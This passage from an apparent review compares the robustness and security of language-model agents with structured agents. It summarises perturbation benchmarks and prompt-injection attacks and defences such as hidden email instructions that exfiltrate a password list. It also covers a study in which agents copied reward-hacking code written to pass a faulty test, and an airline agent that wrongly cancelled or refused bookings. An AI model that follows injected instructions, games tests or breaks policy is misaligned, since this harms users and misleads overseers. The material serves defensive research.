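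Many designs mix fixed code and model decisions at run time. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi and colleagues put the program in control, but the model can respond to a call by starting another function, which is again ordinary code with model calls inside it. Code enforces the rules at every level, but nobody can list the full sequence of calls in advance. *Bellman Language Models* describes a simpler division for telephone support, in which a fixed controller sends every message that its rules determine. When a customer says something the rules don't cover, the designers can either pass that turn to a language model or have the controller ask a fixed question about what the customer sees on the phone. If they choose the fixed question, the running system contains no language model. If they pass the turn to a model, the system is a hybrid only on those turns.

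## Tests with noisy inputs, broken tools and changing conditions

In everyday use, an agent receives vague requests, outdated procedures and error messages from its tools. Several studies from 2026 recreated these conditions. None tested a purely structured agent, so they can't settle which design is more robust, but they show which disturbances disrupt language-model agents most. Some of those disturbances would affect a written program very differently.

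### Disturbing a task without changing its answer

Suppose a tester deletes the booking number from a customer's message. A failure is evidence about the agent only if the agent could have looked the number up or asked for it.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, guard against this in four steps:

1. A language model chooses one part of the task to disturb: the user's message, the written procedure, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. It also chooses whether to remove needed information, add irrelevant information or put in something wrong. This gives 12 combinations.
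2. A model writes the edit and leaves everything else alone.
3. If the edit removes something essential, the researchers adapt the test so that a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks. The correct answer stays the same.
4. A separate model checks that only the chosen part changed, that the goal is the same, that some route to the answer remains and that the task still runs. The system rewrites any edit that fails.

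One task asks how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The edit removed the figure 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent didn't reread the slides or ask. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

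Language models make most of these checks, and they can miss a change in meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of reworded questions, also had three human experts label samples of the changes most likely to alter a question's meaning.

### What ten models lost

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that use several software applications, and grades each as pass or fail. Each model attempted every task once undisturbed and once with each of the 12 disturbances, always in the same harness.

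| Model | APEX-Agents, normal → disturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, normal → disturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
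| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when the tasks were disturbed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best undisturbed score on APEX-Agents and the largest relative loss. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but with only ten models, the link between capability and robustness could be due to chance. Some of the Toolathlon losses are also calculated from very few successes. For example, GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 undisturbed tasks. If it had solved three, the same disturbed score would be a loss of 41%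 instead of 55.6%.

The most harmful disturbance depended on the type of work. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedure did the most damage, and irrelevant additions were worse than gaps or errors. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's message stood out as the most harmful combination of disturbance type and location. These comparisons use only the five models with full results for every combination.

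A small edit to an agent's tools could do more harm than a large one. Giving a tool a false description, such as saying that a file reader opens only certain file types, lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success by 21 points. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five points. A missing tool soon becomes obvious, while a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error. Each group contained only 19 to 23 edits, so these effect sizes are rough.

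Successful runs also used more tokens when there were disturbances. Hunyuan-3-High's used 73% more on average, although the median hardly changed. A few runs that looped account for the increase, so an operator might need a limit on tokens per run more than a larger token budget.

### Errors that agents carried forward

Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after solving the normal version. In 27 of them, the agent's written reasoning never suggested that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two others, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent did not express suspicion in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered the instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later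 steps.

Chance probably explains few of the 20 Toolathlon failures in this set. The model solved seven normal tasks, which have 84 disturbed versions, and it failed 20 of those versions. Its 64 successes on the rest match its overall score on disturbed tasks, so it apparently never solved a disturbed task whose normal version it had failed. If its results varied widely by chance between runs, it would have solved some of those tasks.

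The audit explains much less about APEX-Agents, where this model lost 41 points. Only ten of the 30 audited runs came from APEX-Agents, and ten complete failures among 300 runs lower the average by at most 3.3 points. The audit also covers only one model's failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a problem and recover. The edits had to be plausible and leave no trace, which made them harder to spot than many real mistakes.

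### A game in which the rules and the player change

AgentPerturb alters what an agent reads, but the world itself stays still. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, put five models into a grid game where it does not. The player has to collect three keys and open a door while seeing only the surrounding 5 × 5 squares. Four kinds of difficulty run at once:

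- **Hidden rules.** Touching a "rule tile" may produce a key, a hazard or nothing, depending partly on the player's energy, and the instructions don't reveal the rule.
- **Noisy signals.** Up to 20% of the squares in view may show the wrong symbol, and up to 10% of moves fail.
- **Changing surroundings.** Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game moves the player to another square.
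- **A changing player.** After 100 steps, moving becomes less reliable and looking around costs more energy.

Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

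Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, spent much of its early energy touching tiles to see what happened. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves looking around, and it took the fewest steps when it won. Most of the other differences are too small to rank the models, since 25 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true success rate from about 37% to 63%.

The game provides little evidence about how agents handle changes in themselves. Apart from Qwen3's single win, winning games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before the change at step 100. Some losses may also have been unavoidable, because the program places only two of the three required keys. The third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden square, and both depend on chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka nevertheless describe every game as solvable.

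The paper also tested several difficulties one at a time, and some models did better with more noise or more frequent relocation. It suggests that disruption can help an agent explore. But these gains could be due to chance, because each point on the graphs covers only five games, and a player that wins half of its games will win at least four out of five about 19% of the time. A scripted player that knew the hidden rules would have been useful, because its losses would show how many games were unwinnable.

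### Tool faults, new formats and new wording

Agents look much sturdier in the Princeton measurements. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their capped ratio of disturbed to normal accuracy separately for tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests. Averaging the published scores over all listed agents gives:

| Page | Tool faults | Changed formats | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both benchmarks, 15 agents | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
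| GAIA, 12 agents | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench airline, original tasks, 13 agents | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The first row comes from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 13 of the 15 agents got the lowest of their three scores on rewording. The other rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*. On GAIA, one agent kept only 60% of its accuracy after rewording. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because a request leads to only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can start an entirely different web search.

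The fault scores are high partly because agents encountered few faults. The test selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, the harness then retries each of these calls up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten tool calls in a task therefore has about a 19% chance of seeing any fault. In addition, 90% of the simulated faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, which all produce an explicit error, unlike the false tool descriptions that did so much harm in AgentPerturb.

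The format changes are more realistic. In one example, a flight record's "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", its departure time changes from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and an extra layer of labels surrounds the whole record. When the agent sends a value back under the new name, the harness translates it for the unchanged database, so the task remains solvable.

For the wording test, GPT-4o writes the paraphrases and adds typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The described procedure removes very short versions but does not check that the meaning stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. It also replaces "the most recent census data" with "recent census data". Some changes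 in accuracy may therefore come from a change in the question's meaning.

A weak agent can score high because the ratio leaves out tasks the agent fails in both conditions. One agent had an accuracy of only 21.3% on the original airline tasks but a perfect 1.00 for tool faults. The do-nothing agent that scores 38% on those tasks would get 1.00 for faults, formats and wording, and so rank first for robustness. The cap lowers weak agents' scores slightly more than strong agents', because a chance rise counts as 1.00 while a chance fall counts in full, and chance changes the ratio more when there are few successes.

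### Why wording matters more than layout

A larger comparison also found that rewording a question affects agents more than changing its presentation. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes of order or format and added distractions. It tested 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, using ten models, 1,530 questions and about 11,150 altered versions. Rewording changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than a presentation change of similar severity. An earlier version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, reports that rewording had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations.

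Comparisons between kinds of change need to match them for severity, because a paraphrase usually changes more text than a new layout does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measured how much irrelevant changes affected agents' decisions to break a rule, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. New tool names scored between 0.11 and 0.16, new formatting between 0.20 and 0.25, and new wording above 0.53. The effect also tended to grow with the amount of text that changed, so these differences may partly reflect severity.

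Zhang and Guo's result concerns changed answers, which are not always worse. Their benchmarks consist of mathematics problems and factual questions, with no customers or databases, so the gap may be a different size for agents that take actions. The result is still consistent with the Princeton scores. A plausible explanation is that a new layout keeps the wording of the request, while a paraphrase replaces the words the model uses to work out what to do.

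### Other agents as a source of disturbance

An agent in a team also reads what its teammates have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether this spreads cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it.

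When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the effect of the record. The teams' own behaviour determined who saw a cheat, and a problem that invites cheating is likely to produce both a first cheat and later copies. Another experiment avoided this by fixing the number of accepted cheats in the record. For the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one. One sentence in the team instructions may explain much of the high starting rate. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence,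 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

Catching the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, and even a rejected one shows them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent helped much more before a cheat was accepted than after. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

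Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore don't describe language-model agents in general. They are also limited to programming problems with one faulty test each.

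A fixed rule contributed to the spread, because ordinary code assigned the accepted label after checking only the visible tests. Vaid recommends granting the label only after the work passes hidden tests. The existing check worked as written, so this is a case for better structure around the agents.

### What the same disturbances would do to a program

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* comes closest to testing how structure holds up under changed wording. In one of its designs, a coded gate matches each request to a step in a procedure and blocks steps that are not allowed yet. With familiar paraphrases swapped around, which the gate's designers had provided for, the gated agent scored 0.98, while the same model working from the plain transcript scored 0.30. When another model wrote phrasings that were new to the gate's matcher, the matcher became the weak point, failing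 on requests that the agent's own model interpreted correctly.

Field names can cause the same trouble. Suppose the airline's cancellation program reads the booking time like this:

```
booked = record.get("created_at")
if booked is not None and now - booked < 24 hours:
    cancel(record)
else:
    refuse(record)
```

One night the database supplier renames "created_at" to "createdAt", and the program finds nothing under the old name. What happens next depends on a choice that its programmer may hardly have thought about:

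| What the program does when the field is missing | Result after the rename |
|---|---|
| Stops with an error | It handles no requests until someone repairs it |
| Treats the booking as too old, as above | It refuses a customer who booked two hours ago |
| Treats the booking as new | It cancels a booking that is three weeks old |

The Princeton format scores suggest that a language-model agent will probably recognise "createdAt" as the booking time. It loses this advantage if the supplier keeps the field's name but changes its meaning, so that it holds the time of the last edit. Both agents would then calculate the wrong age, unless the tool's description mentions the change and the model takes it into account.

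An agent that can read the new name may still fail more often than a program that can't. Suppose the airline handles 10,000 cancellations a month, and its language-model agent normally gets 80% right but keeps only 95% of that accuracy after the update. The agent then makes 400 extra mistakes a month. A program that stops with an error completes no cancellations, so it reaches 400 failures in about 29 hours. If staff notice the halt and add the new name within a day, the program causes fewer failures than that, and all of them are visible. If the program instead refuses eligible customers without reporting an error, the fault could last for weeks. Checking at the start of each run that every required field exists would make that fault visible.

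## Tests against deliberate attackers

Unlike a supplier who renames a database field, an attacker wants the agent to make one particular mistake and keeps revising the input until it does. During 2026, the newest language models became much harder to attack in this way. Structure around a model can rule out some attacks altogether, but it usually also stops the agent from completing some legitimate tasks.

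### Instructions and data in the same text

Every message in a model's context has a role label (developer, user, model or tool). But Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the software joins all the messages into a single string before the model processes them. Training makes a model more likely to follow the user's messages than instructions in a tool's output, but no mechanism enforces this priority. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *AgentDojo* that language models lack "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data".

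An attacker can put instructions into an email, a web page or a calendar invitation and wait for an agent to read them. If the agent follows them, it acts with the user's permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists what an attacker might want from an email assistant, such as private data, a message to a colleague in the user's name, or the deletion of an important warning. Sometimes the attacker is the user, as when a customer tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a huge discount.

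AgentDojo was an influential early test of such attacks. It has 97 tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. Pairing each task with every attacker goal for the same setting gives 629 cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. Ordinary code checks the account afterwards, because a language model judge might also follow the injected instructions.

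Without an attack, the 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

Leading models now resist AgentDojo's attack texts every time with no added defence, according to *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which left the test out of its experiments for that reason. But developers can train models to resist a published set of attacks, so this is weak evidence that the models would resist new ones.

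### Attack rates in 2026

AI companies now publish attack success rates for new models, often from tests by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Gray Swan results for Anthropic's models, and VentureBeat reports earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

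| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
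| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The table shows large gains between successive models from each company, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is more secure than Astra, because OpenAI and Anthropic may not have used the same attacks. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Every attack on one model failed in one environment, while most succeeded against the same model in another.

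In the graphical interface, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 was 17.8% for a single attempt and no higher than 79% after 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight. The model was probably easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard in others, so the single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

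Attackers in these tests may also have known less than real attackers would. The attacks in OpenAI's test came from competitions held by April 2026, five months before Astra's release, so presumably nobody tailored them to Astra. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker, so an unfamiliar kind might succeed more often. Even at 99.79%, an assistant that read 10,000 malicious emails would follow the instructions in about 21 of them.

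OpenAI also left improper instructions on a simulated message board where agents would find them. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Claude Opus 5 did not fail in any of 129 browser scenarios, but by the rule of three, its failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

These rates measure only whether attacks succeed, so an agent that refused every task would score 0%. Reported results can also conflict. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card reported this under a reassuring headline. Both claims could be true if the model improved on one test and got worse on others.

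Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that rely on filtering or training. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which they defeated twelve such defences. Several research groups therefore try to limit what an agent can do even when its model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Sending a file, step by step

Suppose Maya tells her email assistant, "Read the latest email from Tom, my accountant, and send him the file he needs." An attacker has hidden an instruction in that email to send Maya's password list to a stranger. Once an ordinary agent has read the email, its next tool call may send the stranger that list.

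To prevent this, the assistant can write its plan before it opens the email:

1. Read Tom's latest email.
2. Find the name of the file he wants.
3. Send that file to the address for Tom in Maya's contacts.

Ordinary code then runs the plan. The hidden instructions can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan fixed both before the text arrived. But they can influence the values that pass through the plan. If the model that reads the email returns the password list as the file Tom wants, Tom will receive it.

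The model that reads the email doesn't need any tools. In a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns an answer, which ordinary code stores in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name, so it can order the assistant to send "$file" to Tom without reading anything the attacker wrote. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can also restrict the form of the answer. If the quarantined model has to pick one of the three files in Maya's tax folder, it can't pick the password list.

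When no such short list exists, the assistant can label data by origin. FIDES gives every value two labels. One records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the value, and the other lists the people who may read it. A combination of values is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. For example, if Maya, Tom and Ana may read one document, and Tom, Ana and Raj may read another, only Tom and Ana may read a summary of both.

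Just before each tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy. For Maya's assistant, the policy could allow the agent to send file f to a set of recipients R only if two conditions hold:

- The decision to send and the choice of recipients depend only on trusted sources.
- R ⊆ readers(f), meaning that every recipient may read the file.

The decision to send came from Maya's request, and Tom's address came from her contacts, so the first condition holds. Only Maya may read the password list, so the second condition fails and the code does not send it. If the quarantined model returns the name of a tax file that Tom may read, the code sends that file.

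CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines these ideas. A model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why this protects more than a sandbox, which only limits the channels a program can use. If a sandbox permits email, injected instructions can still make an agent send private data in a plausible message. But the paper also warns that some Python features make it hard to guarantee how information flows, and recommends a smaller language built for security.

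An assistant of this kind is much like a BDI agent. It commits to a plan and checks a fixed condition before each important action. The main difference is that a language model writes a new plan for every request, so nobody has to write a plan library, but the policies still have to be written.

### When to take the tools away

A simpler defence is to disable dangerous tools once the agent has read untrusted text. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to find out when this works. The usual definition of security is too strict for a useful assistant because it would forbid revealing anything. For example, if Maya lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, a stranger can learn when she is free without any attack.

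Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what the reference agent would also reveal. By this standard, tricking the assistant into adding a password reset code is a leak, but tricking it into sending the calendar is not, because the assistant would also have sent the calendar in response to an honest meeting request.

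The main theorem covers plans fixed in advance. It shows that an agent following any such plan is secure if the software disables every tool that injected text could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that whether the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees outgoing messages but not their exact timing.

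The defence also depends on when the agent disables a tool. Suppose an agent reads an email, disables sending, and then opens a secret file. The file is safe, but text injected in the email could already have made the agent send private data it remembered from an earlier session. Disabling sending before the agent opens the email prevents this.

This defence would also make Maya's request impossible, because her assistant has to send a file after reading an email. This loss doesn't show up in the security proof because the reference agent has the same restriction. Dongol points out that software that blocked every tool call would pass too, so developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

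### The cost in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The table shows the injections that succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
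|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Plain loop with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The label checks stopped every injection, but they halved the number of tasks the plain loop completed. Once that agent read any untrusted text, its whole context became untrusted and the checks blocked most important actions. The drop was smaller for FIDES because it kept untrusted text in variables.

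Under attack, the plain loop's average task completion fell from 84% to 72%, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50%. FIDES was more robust relative to its score without attacks, and no injection succeeded against it, but the plain loop still completed more of the users' tasks. The better choice depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

In some of the lost tasks, the agent's actions are supposed to depend on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a bill and pay it, which the label checks cannot distinguish from an attack. About 43% of the Slack and banking tasks depended on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the names of variables. OpenAI's o1, a better model, made fewer of these mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

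Hiding text can also lead an agent to the right result for a poor reason. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the transaction's description, which was stored in a variable. It judged a large payment suspicious without reading the description and changed the password, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

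The choice of labels also helped produce the perfect security score. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it must either distrust more fields, which would block more tasks, or risk trusting one that an attacker can change.

Labels only get stricter as an agent works, so an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to do anything important afterwards. APPA, the 2026 system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, is designed to recover the tasks lost this way. When APPA blocks a call, it gives the agent ways to make the call acceptable, such as completing a missing step, getting approval for that exact call, or passing the data through a trusted filter that removes personal details. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material.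 The copy can return only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software then discards everything else the copy read.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested this with three models on 24 tasks from a benchmark called AgentThreatBench and 20 office scenarios called Bench-Corp. In half the runs, the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data, so security did not depend on the model resisting the attacks. No attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 runs.

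On Bench-Corp, the protected agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks, only a few points below the 90% to 92.5% for comparable agents with permissive settings. However, 30% to 39.5% of attacks on the permissive agents succeeded. Removing the suggested remedies reduced task completion the most. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without the remedies.

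Security checks reduced task completion more in AgentThreatBench's memory tasks. Under ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150 runs, while a version of FIDES that did not check the path from the agent's memory to the user completed all 150. But when the prompts encouraged the models to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against that version of FIDES.

The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.2% on the attack rate. If runs of the same design always gave the same result, the upper bound for new designs would be about 7%. Kravchenko and colleagues also wrote the FIDES policies for the comparison, and these lacked several rules that Bench-Corp requires. APPA's large lead over FIDES on that test is therefore mainly evidence about the policies. Neither APPA nor FIDES faced attackers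 who could study its policy and revise their attacks.

These designs are only beginning to come into use. Mandl and colleagues describe APPA's open-source version as a preview published for comment. They also describe a standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that defines points at which separate software can allow, change or refuse an agent's actions.

### What gets past these defences

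A plan can run as written and still deliver false information. If Maya asks for a summary of three emails, a hidden instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Restricting the answer's format limits such attacks but does not prevent them. For example, a malicious bug report can't add a field to APPA's form, but it can cause the temporary copy to report a severe problem as minor.

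Labels can also miss information that an attacker infers from the agent's behaviour. Costa and colleagues prevent direct flows of private data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer some of it. If an assistant books a lawyer only when it finds a certain letter, anyone who sees the booking learns that the letter exists.

The checks also depend on correct policies. One Bench-Corp tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check that considers only what the agent read before the call will allow it, because the agent hadn't read the ledger. APPA catches it by working out in advance what the call will read, but only if someone has described the tool correctly. Permissions can also interact unexpectedly. *Agenra* (2026), which uses a verified program to check each tool call, describes a policy that would let an agent delete the same item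 twice using two different permissions. Companies change their permissions regularly, and each change can introduce an error like this.

Fixed plans can also be too permissive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is allowed only to find and move files. An attacker could inject text that makes it move sensitive documents to a public network drive, even though both commands seem harmless.

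Many systems leave difficult cases to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful users can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

The scope of an approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and the approval allows the agent to send one email with any content. The hidden instructions take effect after the approval but before the planned reply, so the agent uses up the approval by sending private data, and the software then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact text, the attacker can no longer obtain the private data this way. An attacker who can time the agent's messages might still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

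### Attacks on structured agents

There seems to be no published test in which equally skilled attackers tried to defeat a BDI agent and a language-model agent doing the same job. The comparison therefore has to rest on how each design works and on experience with older software.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many early websites created database commands by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would treat as part of the command. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value. The attack still works on programs that insert the visitor's text directly into the command.

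Language models have no equivalent of the placeholder, because a model has to interpret text to be useful. The variables in FIDES apply the same idea outside the model, by letting the planning model refer to a value without reading it. A BDI agent separates instructions from data by design. Because its rules are code and its beliefs are data, instructions in a customer's message can't become a new rule.

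But neither a parameterised query nor a belief store ensures that a value is true. A false entry in the insurance field of the airline's web form would still get a booking cancelled. Robots face the same problem when someone sends false location signals or covers a camera. Language-model agents are also vulnerable to false data. They could in principle notice implausible values, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely did so in the AgentPerturb failures.

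The usual protection is to check where information came from. Jason, the BDI language, records whether each belief came from the agent's own perception, its own reasoning or a named other agent. The airline's guard could therefore require that the belief about insurance come from the insurer. These records serve much the same purpose as the origin labels in FIDES. But Jason also lets agents send one another goals and even plans. If a programmer lets an agent accept plans from anyone, an attacker can give it instructions as in prompt injection, except that they are written in a formal language.

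Many hybrids are also vulnerable where a language model translates a customer's words into a goal. Misleading names caused planning errors at a similar step, and injected text could turn a question about baggage into a request to cancel. The guard would still stop the agent from cancelling an ineligible booking, but not an eligible one that the customer wanted to keep.

Attackers can also exploit fixed rules. Under the airline's 24-hour rule, a trader could reserve ten seats, cancel them after 23 hours and reserve them again, holding them for days for free. If a bank reviews every transfer above a certain amount, criminals can avoid review by sending slightly less. As with other faults in fixed rules, the same trick works every time until someone corrects the rule.

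But structured agents don't have to be predictable. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule police checkpoints at random, with more frequent checks where an attack would do the most harm. Someone who knew the program's rules still couldn't tell where the police would be on a given morning.

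## Failure records and systems in use

Tests and simulated attacks cover only the conditions that researchers think of. Records of failed runs and reports from systems in use also include failures that nobody planned. But most of these records leave out how often the same system succeeded, so they are much better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

### Seven failed airline conversations

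Winikoff examined Qwen3-Max's seven failures in the 50 airline runs displayed on the τ²-bench website. The table lists these failures, and its last column covers a simple remedy, code that checks every cancellation, change or payment against the policy just before it takes effect.

| Task | What the model did | Would the check have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancelled a booking more than 24 hours old, after comparing the dates but not the times | Yes |
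| 36 | Changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids, for a customer in a very difficult situation | Yes |
| 37 | Refused to cancel a business-class booking that the customer had been unable to use | No, because there was no action to check |
| 32 | Handed a flight change to a human unnecessarily | No |
| 2 | Handed over a customer to whom the airline owed $50 for a delay | No |
| 42 | Apparently cancelled three flights instead of two, when asked to find and cancel the unneeded ones | Only if the third was ineligible |
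| 27 | Refused compensation for a delayed flight, apparently correctly | No, the check would have agreed with the model |

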